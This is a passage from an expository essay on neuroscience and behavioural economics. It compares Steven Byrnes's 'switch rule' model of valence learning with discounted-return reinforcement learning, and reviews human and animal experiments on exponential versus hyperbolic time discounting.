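The switch rule and the summation rule can lead to different choices. Suppose one option brings rewards of 4, 3 and −1 on the next three steps, and another brings a single reward of 5 on the next step. Under the summation rule with γ = 0.9, the first option is worth 4 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × (−1) = 5.89 and the second is worth 5, so the first is chosen. Under the switch rule, only the next reward counts, so the options are worth 4 and 5 and the second is chosen.

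The summation rule is the Bellman equation, V = r + γV′. The switch rule, without discounting, is V = r if a reward comes on the next step and V = V′ if none does. Under the switch rule, later rewards therefore don't affect the value until the next reward has arrived. As someone moves through the first option, the two values change as follows.

| Point in the sequence | Summation rule, γ = 0.9 | Switch rule |
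|---|---|---|
| Before the 4 | 5.89 | 4 |
| Before the 3 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Before the −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the next reward is uncertain, the switch rule uses its average, so an even chance of 10 or 2 counts as 6.

In Go, the two rules give the same values because the only reward comes at the end. Each earlier move has a reward of 0 under the summation rule, but must have no reward at all under the switch rule, because a reward of 0 would count as the next reward and make every position before it worth 0. The rules also give the same value for a single reward if both discount. At γ = 0.9, a lone reward of 5 on the third step is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 under either rule.

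Byrnes places the brain much nearer the switch rule, though not exactly on it, mainly because of his experience of stubbing a toe. The pain sometimes lasts 20 seconds and sometimes 40, yet he doesn't think of the longer pain as twice as bad, and five minutes later he couldn't say which it had been. If each second of pain counts as −1, an undiscounted sum would be −20 for the shorter pain and −40 for the longer, while the switch rule would give −1 just before either. He links this experience to the peak-end rule, a finding about how people remember episodes.

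The stubbed toe is weak evidence, because a poor memory for how long a pain lasted doesn't show that the brain ignored its length when learning to avoid table legs. Byrnes also acknowledges that the summation rule could produce the same result if the size of each reward depended on the value the brain had already assigned. With that freedom, either rule can produce the same values as the other. For the option with rewards of 4, 3 and −1, a switch learner's values would match those of the summation rule with γ = 0.9 if its innate circuits issued overrides of 5.89, 2.1 and −1 instead. Conversely, a summation learner with the same γ that received 1.3, 3.9 and −1 would value the sequence at 1.3 + 3.51 − 0.81 = 4 at the start, then at 3, then at −1, as the switch rule does with the original rewards. Researchers can't distinguish the rules by observing choices alone unless they know independently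 what the rewards are.

### Learning about a distant holiday

The valence predictor predicts only a fraction of a second ahead (Byrnes uses 0.3 seconds for illustration). When an override comes, its value serves as the correct answer for the guess made just before. Otherwise, the present guess serves as the correct answer for the guess made 0.3 seconds earlier. Byrnes argues that with enough practice, these two corrections make the predictor's output match the next override, however far off it is.

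In the simplest forms of TD learning, the lesson moves back one step per attempt, which is too slow to explain how people learn to book holidays a month ahead. A month contains 8.64 million steps of 0.3 seconds, which Byrnes rounds up to ten million, so a person would have to take about that many holidays first.

His solution is that part of the thought stays the same throughout. The concept "my holiday" is active when a woman books the flight, when she packs, and when she lies on the beach. If the predictor attaches its prediction to that concept, what it learns on the beach applies the next time she thinks about booking, and a single good holiday may be enough for it to learn this.

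This could plausibly speed up learning, but it doesn't particularly support the switch rule, because a summation learner using the same concept would benefit in the same way. It also leaves the hardest part to the cortex, forming the concept and working out which actions lead to the beach. Reinforcement learning has its own methods for long tasks. One is the option, an abstract action such as "forage in this patch" that starts a routine of smaller actions and runs until the routine ends.

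A stable concept fits awkwardly with exponential discounting. If the predictor responded only to "my holiday", its guess would be the same a month before departure as an hour before. For the guess to rise as the date approached, something else in the thought would have to change, such as a sense of how near the holiday was. The discount factor would also have to be very close to 1. With γ = 0.99 per step, the effective horizon is only 30 seconds. For a holiday to keep half its value over a month of delay, γ would have to be about 0.99999992. Discounting over days, or over whole stages of a plan, avoids such numbers, but then we would need to explain how the brain divides time into those stages.

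People also interrupt plans and resume them later. Byrnes describes a student who is wondering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation when a phone alarm reminds her of an appointment. Her thoughts suddenly seem better or worse, depending on the appointment, but this change isn't evidence about whether taking the square root is a good idea. Ordinary TD learning would treat it as evidence, so Byrnes supposes that the brain briefly switches off learning at such interruptions. He suggests a type of cell in the striatum that might do this.

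Byrnes takes his real-life example of an override during a single stable thought from the psychiatrist David Burns. As a schoolboy afraid of heights, Burns stood terrified at the top of a 12-foot ladder for about 15 minutes. Then the fear suddenly vanished, and it didn't return when he climbed ladders later. Byrnes suggests that the boy's predictors kept triggering fear because nothing in his situation had changed, until an innate circuit overrode them and they learned from the correction. The story fits the model, but it would also fit any theory in which fear fades when nothing bad happens.

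### The jelly bean and the return of the sum

Byrnes argues that people who follow the switch rule can still take the future into account. Suppose eating a delicious jelly bean now means a monster will bite off your arm tomorrow. A learner that looked only at the next reward, the taste of the bean, would eat it. Byrnes says he wouldn't, because he would be thinking about tomorrow, and the thought of losing an arm makes the whole plan seem bad.

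This answer relies on how the brain scores a thought that has both good and bad parts. *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* proposes that the learned guess is roughly linear, meaning that each part of the thought contributes its own valence with a certain weight:

valence guess ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the valences the brain has learned for the concepts in the thought, and the weights depend on how the person is thinking about them. If the bean has a valence of 1, the lost arm has a valence of −100, and each has a weight of 1, the plan scores −99 and the person leaves the bean alone. If the person doesn't think about losing the arm, its weight is 0, the plan scores 1, and the person eats the bean.

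On Byrnes's account, there is therefore still a weighted sum, but it covers only what is in the thought, and the weights follow attention. It would equal the discounted return if the thought included every future reward, each concept's valence matched the reward it stood for, and each weight were the γ, γ² or γ³ for its delay. The sum may be close to the discounted return when a person knows the facts and thinks carefully, and far from it when they are tired, hurried or absorbed in the bean.

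Byrnes describes the formula both as additive and as some kind of weighted average. Suppose a good lunch is worth 10 and a pleasant walk to it is worth 2. If valences add, thinking of the walk too raises the plan's score from 10 to 12. If they are averaged with equal weights, it lowers the score to 6. Someone maximising a total would never find a plan less attractive because it included an extra pleasure, so an average is further from maximising than a sum is. An experiment could distinguish the two.

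The linear rule has apparent exceptions. People enjoy the thought of an enemy's defeat, although the thought contains the enemy, and they like the idea of avoiding traffic, although it contains traffic. Byrnes rewrote his answer to this problem in June 2026. He now says that only the learned guess is linear and that innate social drives can override it, as when a person enjoys an enemy's defeat. Someone who thinks of avoiding traffic is probably picturing a clear road. Byrnes isn't sure of all the details. His answer makes the rule harder to test, since any exception might be due to an override.

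It is also unclear whether the refusal would last with experience. If the harm is milder, such as a headache the next morning, a man might accept it many times for a pleasant drink. Each time, the first override after his decision is the pleasure of the drink. On the switch rule, this should train the predictor to rate deciding to drink as good, even when the thought includes the headache. But the headache brings a negative override the next day, which should keep the concept of a headache unattractive. The verbal model doesn't determine which effect would be stronger, since that would depend on the sizes of the two overrides and on what he has in mind at each moment.

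### Why people do more than daydream

If thoughts of good things have positive valence, we might expect people to just lie back and imagine them. Byrnes's running example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake. One reader objected that vividly imagining eating the cake brings it to mind far more strongly than looking up the nearest cash machine to get money for the eggs and milk to bake one, although the search is more likely to lead to eating cake.

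Byrnes replies that the cortex must contain signals that distinguish a workable plan from a fantasy, since people can tell which they are having. Early in life, the predictor learns that these signals matter, because a fork on its way to the mouth is usually followed by cake, a firm plan is often followed by the fork, and idle musing is occasionally followed by a plan. Suppose the cake is worth 10, a firm plan leads to cake eight times in ten, an idle thought leads to a firm plan one time in ten, and all other outcomes are worth 0. The plan is then worth 8 and the idle thought 0.8. Musing is therefore mildly appealing, but planning is more appealing, and the brain tends to move from musing to planning.

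People do daydream. Carruthers describes someone proofreading an article who reads the word "island" and suddenly pictures tropical fish and banana groves. In his explanation, the word stirs memories of a Caribbean holiday, and their positive valence draws attention to them before the reader is aware of it. Byrnes adds that a fantasy can produce an override by itself, as when someone alone in bed thinks of a joke and laughs. On his account, fantasies therefore appeal to people both for the plans they sometimes lead to and for the enjoyment they give immediately.

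This defence makes the theory more like its rival. To explain why people get out of their chairs, Byrnes has to make a thought's appeal depend on how likely the thought is to lead to the real thing, which is what a value function estimates. The two theories still differ on whether later rewards add to the estimate, and on whether a fact counts when the person isn't thinking of it.

### How the account could fail

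In Byrnes's theory, people do what has positive valence almost by definition, so single actions can't test it. If someone does a thing they hate, Byrnes can always find a motive afterwards. *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* lists getting it over with, morbid curiosity and proving that one can.

But Byrnes also claims, and this could be false, that the brain contains one signal, carried by real neurons, that sums up everything bearing on a thought and determines whether the thought stays. He accepts that a critic may deny that such a signal exists. Carruthers's account gives some reason to doubt it. He attributes good and bad feelings to largely separate networks, and he says emotions prepare the body for action directly. On his account, the sight of a bear sets off both the urge to run and the bad feeling, and the feeling doesn't cause the urge. Byrnes can treat a flinch as an innate reaction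 that involves no plan. But a man who runs for two minutes, chooses a path and climbs a tree is evidently acting on a plan, so Byrnes's theory requires the thought of escaping to have positive valence while the man is terrified. Recordings of the right signal could in principle test whether it does.

Byrnes has also not simulated his circuit. He says he has only run through it in his head, but is optimistic that it would work with suitable adjustments. Readers have found complications, one of which is that the predictor's output affects the events it is supposed to predict. Byrnes illustrates this with digestive enzymes, which the body produces before a meal. Suppose the predictor sets production at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. On 90 per cent of occasions this is too much and an override sets it to 0. On the other 10 per cent it is too little and an override sets it to 10. The overrides average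 1, so the predictor's output falls. It stops falling at 1.7 if the overrides at that level are 0 on 83 per cent of occasions and 10 on 17 per cent, because they then also average 1.7.

Something similar must happen with valence. A person who expects to enjoy parties goes to more of them and gets different rewards from someone who stays at home. The guess settles at a level consistent with the behaviour it causes, so Byrnes concedes that "prediction" is a slightly doubtful word for it. Another reader pointed out that a predictor trained on its own output could swing up and down every 0.3 seconds without registering any error. Byrnes thinks the brain can avoid this, but a simulation would be more convincing than either argument.

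Byrnes also leaves discounting out of his model for simplicity, but lists it among the refinements that real brains may use. When a reader asked why gambling machines that pay at random are so compelling, he speculated that discounting, particularly hyperbolic discounting, might explain it. On a machine that pays on 5 per cent of pulls, any pull might win, whereas on one that pays on every twentieth pull, a player who has just won must make twenty more pulls to win again, and the reward counts for less because it is further off. Evidence that people discount delayed rewards, by whatever curve, is therefore not evidence against his model.

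### Returns over self-chosen goals

Someone who thinks people maximise discounted reward can try to explain acting on thoughts that seem good in the same terms, by letting people choose what counts as a reward. In *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025), the agent chooses a goal g, a situation it wants to reach, and receives a reward of 1 when it is there and 0 everywhere else. The value of a situation is the usual discounted return from those rewards. Researchers call this goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. If the agent is three steps from its goal and stops on arrival, the value at γ = 0.9 is 0.9³ = 0.729, because Gershman counts the present situation as step 0.

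Such an agent has only one reward to look forward to, so the switch and summation rules agree, as they do in Go. Once the man in Byrnes's example has settled on the sweater, either theory can describe his climb. The theories can differ only about how he chose the sweater and what would make him give it up.

The discounted return by itself is a poor guide to choosing goals. Every goal pays 1, so the agent would always pick the nearest one it could reach, and having reached it would pick it again. Gershman suggests that agents choose goals by the prediction errors they expect to encounter on the way, added up and discounted. In that sum, each later estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

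U = V − V̂

where V is the return the agent will really get and V̂ is its present estimate, which has to stay fixed, or nearly so, during the calculation. If the agent rates a goal at 0.3 and could achieve 0.729, the goal has a pull of 0.429. Once the agent has learned the true value, the pull is 0 and it moves on. People lose interest in a maze they have solved, which an agent that simply maximised value would not.

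An agent that sets its own rewards could also cheat by rating every situation as wonderful. Gershman answers that expected prediction error would then fall to 0, since nothing could turn out better than expected. He adds that animals that enjoyed falling off cliffs wouldn't have survived. Byrnes's model has a different safeguard, in which innate circuits train people's predictors, so people can influence the scores only by changing what they think about.

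A return of this kind can probably express everything in Byrnes's model, at least formally. Gershman notes that the two-level problem of choosing goals and then pursuing them can always be rewritten as one ordinary problem, if the description of the situation also includes the agent's internal state. A theorist could include the current thought in that state, so that "keeping my resolution" and "going to that smelly place" become two situations with different goals. But this works only in the way that the reward hypothesis can be made true by letting reward depend on the whole history. The formula can describe a person whose goals change with her train of thought, but it doesn't explain why one thought led her to adopt a goal and another led her to drop it.

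Gershman's own proposal does explain where goals come from, and it differs from Byrnes's. His agent chooses a goal by a discounted sum of expected surprises, while a person in Byrnes's model adopts one because the thought of it appeals to her, whether or not she thinks it would improve on what she already expects. Gershman's evidence includes an experiment by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz, in which four- and five-year-olds could take pencils from a wall, some within easy reach and others only by jumping. Most children took an easy pencil when told to fetch one, but they tended to jump when invited to make a game of it. Gershman interprets the jumping as the efficient pursuit of a different goal, one that teaches children about their own abilities. They may equally have jumped because it seemed fun. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter would need to measure, before the game began,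 what each child expected to achieve.

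## Choice experiments: how people trade delay against amount

To find out which discount curve people follow, researchers usually ask them to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. The task is quick and cheap to run, and most published human discount curves come from it. It has also produced results that no discount curve can explain.

### From choices to a curve

In a common version, the participant sees a fixed later payment, say $100 in a year, next to a list of immediate payments that fall by $2 each row. She takes the immediate payment in the early rows and switches to waiting further down. If she would take $61 now but would wait rather than take $59, then $100 in a year is worth about $60 to her today, which researchers call her indifference point.

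Either curve can fit a single indifference point. An exponential with γ = 0.6 per year and a hyperbola with k = 2/3 per year both value $100 in one year at $60. At longer delays the curves differ. For $100 in five years, the exponential gives 100 × 0.6⁵ = $7.78, while the hyperbola gives 100/(1 + 10/3) = $23.08. Researchers therefore ask about several delays and look for the γ or k that comes closest to all the answers.

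Because people don't answer with perfect consistency, the models usually predict the probability of a choice:

P(later) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(V_L − V_S)))

Here V_L and V_S are the discounted values of the larger and smaller payments, and β measures how reliably the person picks the more valuable one. If β is 0, she chooses at random. A computer finds the values of β and γ (or k) that make her choices most probable.

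### Evidence against a constant rate

In *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002), Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue reviewed three decades of such research and found that the implied discount rates varied enormously between studies. They stressed that people may prefer earlier money for reasons other than impatience. For example, someone may doubt that the researcher will still pay in a year, or expect prices to rise.

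In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) asked 13,629 people in 61 countries the same kinds of questions. The first choice was between about a tenth of the country's average monthly household income now and 10 per cent more in twelve months. For Americans this meant $500 or $550. If they took the $500, the later offer rose to $600 and then $750. If they chose to wait, it fell to $510 and then $505. Further questions, adjusted to these answers, tested for five patterns that a constant discount rate cannot produce if the value of money is proportional to its amount.

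| Pattern | Example | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Takes $500 now over $550 in 12 months, but $550 in 24 months over $500 in 12 | between 13.8% and 40.1% |
| Magnitude effect | Takes $500 now over $550 in 12 months, but $5,500 in 12 months over $5,000 now | 13.8% |
| Gain–loss asymmetry | Takes $500 now over $550 in 12 months, but would pay $500 now over $550 in 12 months | 40.1% |
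| Delay–speedup asymmetry | Won't wait 12 months for an extra $50, but won't pay $50 to receive $550 now instead of in 12 months | between 13.8% and 40.1% |
| Subadditivity | Discounts more over two separate 12-month periods than over the same 24 months at once | 10.7% |

Hyperbolic discounting explains only the present bias. It explains the magnitude effect no better than exponential discounting does, because multiplying both payments by ten multiplies both discounted values by ten on any discount curve. A curve can still fit the magnitude effect if money's value isn't proportional to its amount. Subadditivity is harder to explain. Suppose someone values $100 in two years the same as $80 in one year, and $80 in one year the same as $64 now. On any discount curve, $100 in two years should then be worth $64 now, but a subadditive person asked directly about the two years gives a higher figure,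 such as $70.

Present bias in this study is also not quite the preference reversal that worried Strotz, because participants answered everything on one day.

In all, 54 per cent of participants showed at least one of the patterns, and 33 per cent showed more than one. Some of the other 46 per cent may also have departed mildly from exponential discounting, which the test would not have detected because it used few questions and coarse steps.

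Ruggeri and colleagues also scored everyone from 0 (always patient) to 19 (always impatient). The average was 10.3, and country averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries accounted for at most 20 per cent of the variation in scores and between 2 and 8 per cent of the variation in the individual patterns. National wealth was only weakly associated with the scores (β = −0.07, with scores standardised), but people in countries with very high inflation were much less willing to wait for money. That is sensible if $550 will buy less in a year than $500 buys now, so some of what the task counts as impatience is a reasonable judgement about circumstances. Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge that using hypothetical choices is a limitation, but cite evidence that people choose in much the same way when the money is real.

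### A game in which exponential choices pay

People can behave like exponential discounters when it earns them more. Schweighofer, Shishida and colleagues (2006) showed this in *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*, using a computer game that imitates foraging. They analysed the choices of 20 men, each of whom had 17.5 minutes to earn as much as he could. On every trial, the player saw a white square and a yellow square, both partly black. Completing the white one earned 5 yen and the yellow one 20 yen. Each click took 1.5 seconds and filled in about a tenth of the chosen square, so the amount of black showed roughly how long each would take. The white square needed about 1 to 4 seconds and the yellow about 4 to 14. A new pair then appeared, so spending longer on one square left less time for later ones.

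The two curves lead to different choices in this game. An exponential discounter is indifferent between the squares when 5γ^S = 20γ^L, where S and L are the shorter and longer waits. Only the difference between the waits matters, so if the white square takes a second longer, he will wait one more second for the yellow. A hyperbolic discounter is indifferent when 1 + kL = 4(1 + kS), so he will wait four more seconds. The players accepted 1.1 more seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.51.

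Schweighofer and colleagues then fitted both kinds of curve. Their measure of error averaged 107 for the exponential, and 161 and 155 for two forms of the hyperbola. When they fitted a more flexible formula that includes both curves as special cases, the fits were purely exponential for 14 of the 20 men, nearly exponential for four, and closer to hyperbolic for two. The average γ was 0.77 per second. They calculated that this was almost exactly the discounting that would have earned the most money.

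A γ of 0.77 per second leaves less than a millionth of a reward's value after one minute. People who discounted everything at that rate wouldn't wait a few minutes for food to cook. Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that people adjust their discounting to the task, but the players may not have been discounting delayed money. They received their earnings at the end of the experiment, so choosing a yellow square used up time in which they could have earned more but didn't postpone any payment.

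A player who wanted the highest total could have followed the reward-rate reasoning from the theory of average reward. The yellow square pays 15 yen more than the white one. If he usually earns 2 yen per second, the extra 15 yen is worth up to 7.5 seconds of extra waiting, however long the white square takes. Under this rule, if the white square takes one second longer, he will accept one more second for the yellow square too, as an exponential discounter would. The experiment can't distinguish the two because the payments were always 5 and 20 yen. Adding choices between 10 and 25 yen would distinguish them. The difference is still 15 yen, so a player using the reward-rate rule would accept the same extra wait as before. An exponential discounter would accept less, because 25 is only two and a half times 10, while 20 is four times 5.

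The game therefore supports the behavioural claim in a small world, where players who had practised for at least 17 minutes came close to the strategy that maximised their total reward. It is much weaker evidence that they valued each reward less the longer it was delayed.

### Choosing without discounted values

People may also choose between two payments without working out what either is worth. Ericson, White and colleagues (2015), in *Money Earlier or Later?*, propose that they compare the amounts with each other and the dates with each other, both as plain differences and as proportions, and then weigh up the results:

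score = b₀ + b₁(x₂ − x₁) + b₂(x₂ − x₁)/x* + b₃(t₂ − t₁) + b₄(t₂ − t₁)/t*

The amounts are x₁ and x₂, the delays are t₁ and t₂, x* is the average amount, and t* is the average delay. The higher the score, the more likely the person is to wait. Suppose b₀ is 0, each weight on money is 0.1, and each weight on time is −0.1. For $10 today or $20 tomorrow, the score is 1 + 0.067 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.767, which gives a 68 per cent chance of waiting.

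If both payments move ten days into the future, the one-day difference becomes small relative to the average delay. The last term shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.01, and the chance of waiting rises to 72 per cent. A hyperbolic discounter would also become more likely to wait. If the payments are instead $100 today and $200 tomorrow, the difference in dollars is ten times as large and the chance of waiting exceeds 99 per cent, which is the magnitude effect. The rule produces both patterns without a discount curve.

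Ericson and colleagues tested their rule on 1,000 people recruited online, who each made 25 hypothetical choices. Each of five groups saw the options worded differently. For example, one group chose between $5 today and $10 in four weeks, while another chose between $10 in four weeks and "$10 minus $5 today". The researchers fitted each model to a random three-quarters of the data, used it to predict the remaining quarter, and repeated this 100 times. Testing the models on new choices gives no unfair advantage to those with more adjustable numbers, because a model fitted too closely to one set of choices will predict others badly. In all five groups, their rule and two similar comparison models predicted choices better than exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting, and a version of discounting that adds a penalty for any payment that isn't immediate.

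If people do choose this way, the motivational claim is false for these choices, because under the comparison rule $20 tomorrow has no discounted value of its own. It is attractive or unattractive only in comparison with another payment. Ericson and colleagues suggest that the weights may reflect attention. The weighted sum resembles the one in Byrnes's account, where each part of a thought counts according to how the person is thinking about it.

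But good predictions don't show how any one person decides. Ericson and colleagues point out that their formula could also describe a crowd in which each person makes only one of the comparisons, such as the difference in dollars, and different people make different ones. The formula also requires two dated payments to compare, so it doesn't apply when someone is wondering whether to get up and make coffee.

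### The same curve without a delay

If a hyperbolic curve reflects how people feel about waiting, it should disappear when there is no wait. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tested this with 500 people. In one set of problems, participants said what a payment such as $50 in 12 months was worth to them now. In a matching set, they valued "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking removed 4 per cent and any payment was immediate. The shrunk $50 was worth exactly 50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64, and participants who gave any other answer lost money on average.

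The participants undervalued payments that had shrunk only a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times, so their answers followed a hyperbolic pattern even though the correct values fell exponentially.

To compare the two sets, Enke and colleagues converted each answer into a yearly rate of impatience. Someone who values $40 in one month at $36 now gives up 10 per cent for a month, equivalent to 1 − 0.9¹² = 72 per cent for a year. Someone who values $40 in one year at $30 now gives up only 25 per cent. An exponential discounter would have the same yearly rate at every delay. The rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year in the problems with real delays, and by 4.8 points, or 86 per cent as much, in the shrinking problems. People's answers to matching problems were also correlated (r = 0.34), so those who overvalued heavily shrunk payments tended to value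 distant ones highly.

Other experiments in the same paper supported the same explanation. Enke and colleagues asked 645 people how sure they were of each valuation, and gave them some of the lists twice. When people were certain and consistent, the yearly rate fell only a tenth as steeply as it did otherwise. Another 302 people saw amounts or dates written as sums, such as "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" for $40, and had 25 seconds to answer. Their choices were more hyperbolic than those of people who saw ordinary figures.

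These results show that researchers can't infer a motive from the shape of the curve. A participant who tends to switch near the middle of any list would produce a hyperbolic pattern in both kinds of problem, and her answers would reveal little about how she feels about waiting. For the same reason, the results don't show that people have underlying exponential preferences. In the journal version, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) worded their hypothesis more narrowly, as one about discount rates over money.

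Mistakes could bend the curve in several ways. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* (2025) describes a proposal by Gershman and Bhui in which people estimate a future reward by imagining it, and the error in what they imagine grows with the delay. Suppose the error has a variance of σ²D after a delay of D, and the rewards the person has met before have a variance of s². If she begins with a guess of zero and combines it sensibly with what she imagines, her estimate of a reward A is on average

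A × s²/(s² + σ²D) = A/(1 + kD), where k = σ²/s²

This is a hyperbola, although the calculation includes no impatience. If people try harder to imagine large rewards clearly, σ² and therefore k are smaller for those rewards, which would explain the magnitude effect. Enke and colleagues object that models of this kind usually tie the error to the passing of time, so they can't explain the shrinking problems without being reinterpreted.

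Mistakes don't explain one part of the usual pattern, people's preference for immediate payment. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four or six months into the future, yearly impatience fell by 4.2 percentage points, as expected if immediate money has a special appeal. The equivalent change to the shrinking problems raised the rate by 3.8 points. But the appeal of immediate payment was much weaker than you would expect from the shape of the curve.

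### Money and effort

Economists have a separate objection to the task, which is that people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. Suppose a man can have $50 today or $55 in a month, and he can borrow at 2 per cent a month. However impatient he is to spend $50 on dinner tonight, he should choose the $55, borrow $50, and keep $4 after repaying the loan. His choice then reflects the price of credit rather than how much he dislikes waiting for dinner. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem by reviewing studies of money separately from studies of consumption and effort.

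People can't borrow an hour's work the way they can borrow money. In 2015, the economists Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found considerably more present bias in choices about when to do a tedious task than in choices about when to be paid. Present bias is therefore probably real, and money is a poor way to measure it. Enke and colleagues add that choices about effort also require people to combine amounts with delays, so mistakes may distort the discount curves for effort as well.

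### Self-control as a bargain with later choices

The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2017) thinks hyperbolic discounting is basic and exponential behaviour is what needs explaining. In his view, people and other vertebrates judge delay much as they judge other magnitudes, and this judgement takes the form of a hyperbola. He compares the temporary preference for a smaller, sooner reward to an illusion that remains even when the viewer understands it. He thinks people who behave consistently have learned to control themselves.

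The main method Ainslie describes is to decide a whole series of choices at once. The person in the earlier example discounts by A/(1 + 0.2D) and can have 60 now or 100 in five days. Considered alone, the 100 is worth only 50 to her now, so she takes the 60. If she will face the same choice four times, ten days apart, and must decide all four today, always taking the smaller payment is worth 60 + 20 + 12 + 8.6 = 100.6, and always waiting is worth 50 + 25 + 16.7 + 12.5 = 104.2, so she waits. Bundling changes her choice because the hyperbola's long, flat tail preserves much of the later rewards' value. An exponential discounter gains nothing by bundling, because both values in each later pair shrink in the same proportion. Ainslie cites three sets of experiments, published between 2001 and 2010, that support the prediction.

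People usually don't have to settle their future choices today. Ainslie's solution is that they treat their present choice as evidence about later ones. A woman who is quitting smoking knows that if she smokes today she will probably smoke tomorrow too, so one cigarette puts at risk all the benefits she expects from stopping. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player cooperates only while expecting the other to do so. Here the players are the same woman on successive days. This bargaining produces personal rules, which hold best when they draw a clear line. "No cigarettes" is easier to keep than "only a few", because she can't argue that today's cigarette doesn't count. The method can also do harm, because people who lapse repeatedly may decide that they "can't resist chocolate" and give up trying.

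This account of willpower is attractive, but it relies on two disputed assumptions. The first is that people add up the values of successive rewards. Under Byrnes's switch rule, only the next reward would count, so the person in the example would compare 60 with 50 however many choices she bundled. Byrnes could instead explain the effect by saying that a rule changes what the smoker thinks about when she thinks of a cigarette, just as a New Year's resolution changes the thought of the gym. The second assumption is that the flat tail is a real feature of how people value delayed rewards. Enke and colleagues' results suggest that, for money, much of it comes from mistakes. Ainslie wrote before those results and held that shifting preferences are not errors of reasoning, but he noted that no one had studied whether people change their answers after seeing the consequences.

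His explanation of exponential behaviour also fits the Japanese foraging game badly. The players weren't resisting a temptation, because neither square gave them money sooner. Yet people may treat a win on a screen as a reward. Ainslie describes an experiment by Wittmann and colleagues (2010) in which people chose between amounts of 1 to 24 cents at delays of 2 to 64 seconds. They discounted hyperbolically, although they received all the money at the end of the session. He concludes that the announcements of winnings were rewarding in themselves, like points in a video game. If so, experimenters can't work out when participants were rewarded from when the money arrived.

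Ainslie still holds this view. In *Cognition and valence as chicken and egg* (2025), he lists properties of motivation that may have primitive forms in invertebrates, including its weakening with delay. Byrnes's theory could allow for this, because the thought of a distant reward might be less appealing than the thought of a near one.

### Choices that arrive ready-made

In almost all these experiments, the researcher chooses the options and shows both on a screen, with their amounts and dates. Outside the laboratory, a woman who saves for a holiday first has to think of the holiday, and then of putting money aside for it, perhaps while looking at a coat she would like to buy. Her choice in an experiment can show how she weighs a delay presented to her, but not whether she would have thought of waiting, or what would have kept her saving when she saw the coat.

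The delay–speedup asymmetry comes closer to testing what moves people. Someone who can take $500 now or wait a year for an extra $50 takes the $500. If she is told instead that she will receive $550 in a year and can pay $50 to have it now, she waits. The possible outcomes are the same, $500 today or $550 in a year, so no discount curve that depends only on amounts and dates can explain why she chooses differently. On the idea-based account, she waits in the second case because the thought of paying $50 is unpleasant, and the first description never brought it to mind. A defender of discounting can reply that people value gains and losses differently, and that the second description turns the $50 into a loss. That may well be correct, but then the size of the reward depends on how she thinks about the offer.

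## Animal behaviour: waiting, foraging and reward rate

Experiments with animals avoid the main objection to the money task, because a hungry pigeon can't borrow against future grain and eats its reward as soon as it gets it. But experimenters can't tell a pigeon what the options are, so it has to learn the amounts and delays by trying each option many times. When the same choice is repeated hundreds of times, a long wait also delays every later trial, which makes the results harder to interpret.

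### Mazur's adjusting delay

In the 1980s the psychologist James Mazur devised the adjusting-delay procedure that Kurth-Nelson and Redish later adapted for their simulated animal. In Mazur's version, a pigeon chose between two lit keys. Pecking one gave a small amount of food after a fixed delay. Pecking the other gave more food after a delay that lengthened if the bird kept choosing it and shortened if it didn't. Eventually the bird pecked both keys about equally often. Mazur then changed the fixed delay and started again.

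Write S for the delay to the smaller reward, L for the delay at which the bird is indifferent, and m for how many times larger the later reward is. For a hyperbolic discounter,

L = mS + (m − 1)/k

Suppose an animal chooses between some food after a delay S and m times as much food after a longer delay. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that the longer delay at which the animal is indifferent, plotted against S, forms a straight line with a slope of m. Exponential discounting also predicts a straight line, but with a slope of 1 whatever the amounts. Mazur and Biondi (2009), in *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, compared one portion of food with two, one with three, and two with three, for which the hyperbola predicts slopes of 2, 3 and 1.5. In both species the slope depended on the ratio of the amounts, contrary to exponential discounting.

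The height of the line gives k. If the smaller reward is immediate, an animal will wait up to (m − 1)/k for the larger one. For a double portion (m = 2), it will wait one second if k is 1 per second and five seconds if k is 0.2. Mazur and Biondi estimated from the heights that food may lose value with delay four or five times more slowly for rats than for pigeons.

### The delay after the reward

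An animal that doesn't discount could produce the same lines. Suppose a pigeon tries to maximise food per second, and for each choice it counts the delay D plus a fixed h seconds for everything else, such as eating and waiting for the next trial. An amount A then gives A/(h + D) per second, and the bird is indifferent when L = mS + (m − 1)h. This is Mazur's line with h in place of 1/k, so a steep discounter would make the same choices as a rate-maximiser that counts very little of the time outside the delay.

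Experimenters often add a delay after the smaller reward so that a trial lasts equally long whichever option the animal picks. The central argument of neuroscientist Benjamin Hayden's critical review, *Time discounting and time preference in animals* (2016), is that animals may be trying to maximise their long-run reward rate but failing to count this delay properly. If so, the task doesn't necessarily measure discounting.

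Suppose a rat can have two pellets after 2 seconds or four pellets after 8 seconds. Every trial lasts 20 seconds, so an 18-second delay follows the smaller reward and a 12-second delay follows the larger one.

| | Two pellets after 2 s | Four pellets after 8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Pellets per second, whole trial counted | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Pellets per second, delay after reward ignored | 1.00 | 0.50 |
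| The same, with 10 s added before both rewards | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Waiting earns twice as much, yet a rat that ignores the delay after the reward takes the two pellets. If both rewards come 10 seconds later, the same rat chooses the four pellets, which is a preference reversal. The rat has to ignore most of the post-reward delay for this to happen, since a rat that counted more than a sixth of each delay would choose the four pellets from the start.

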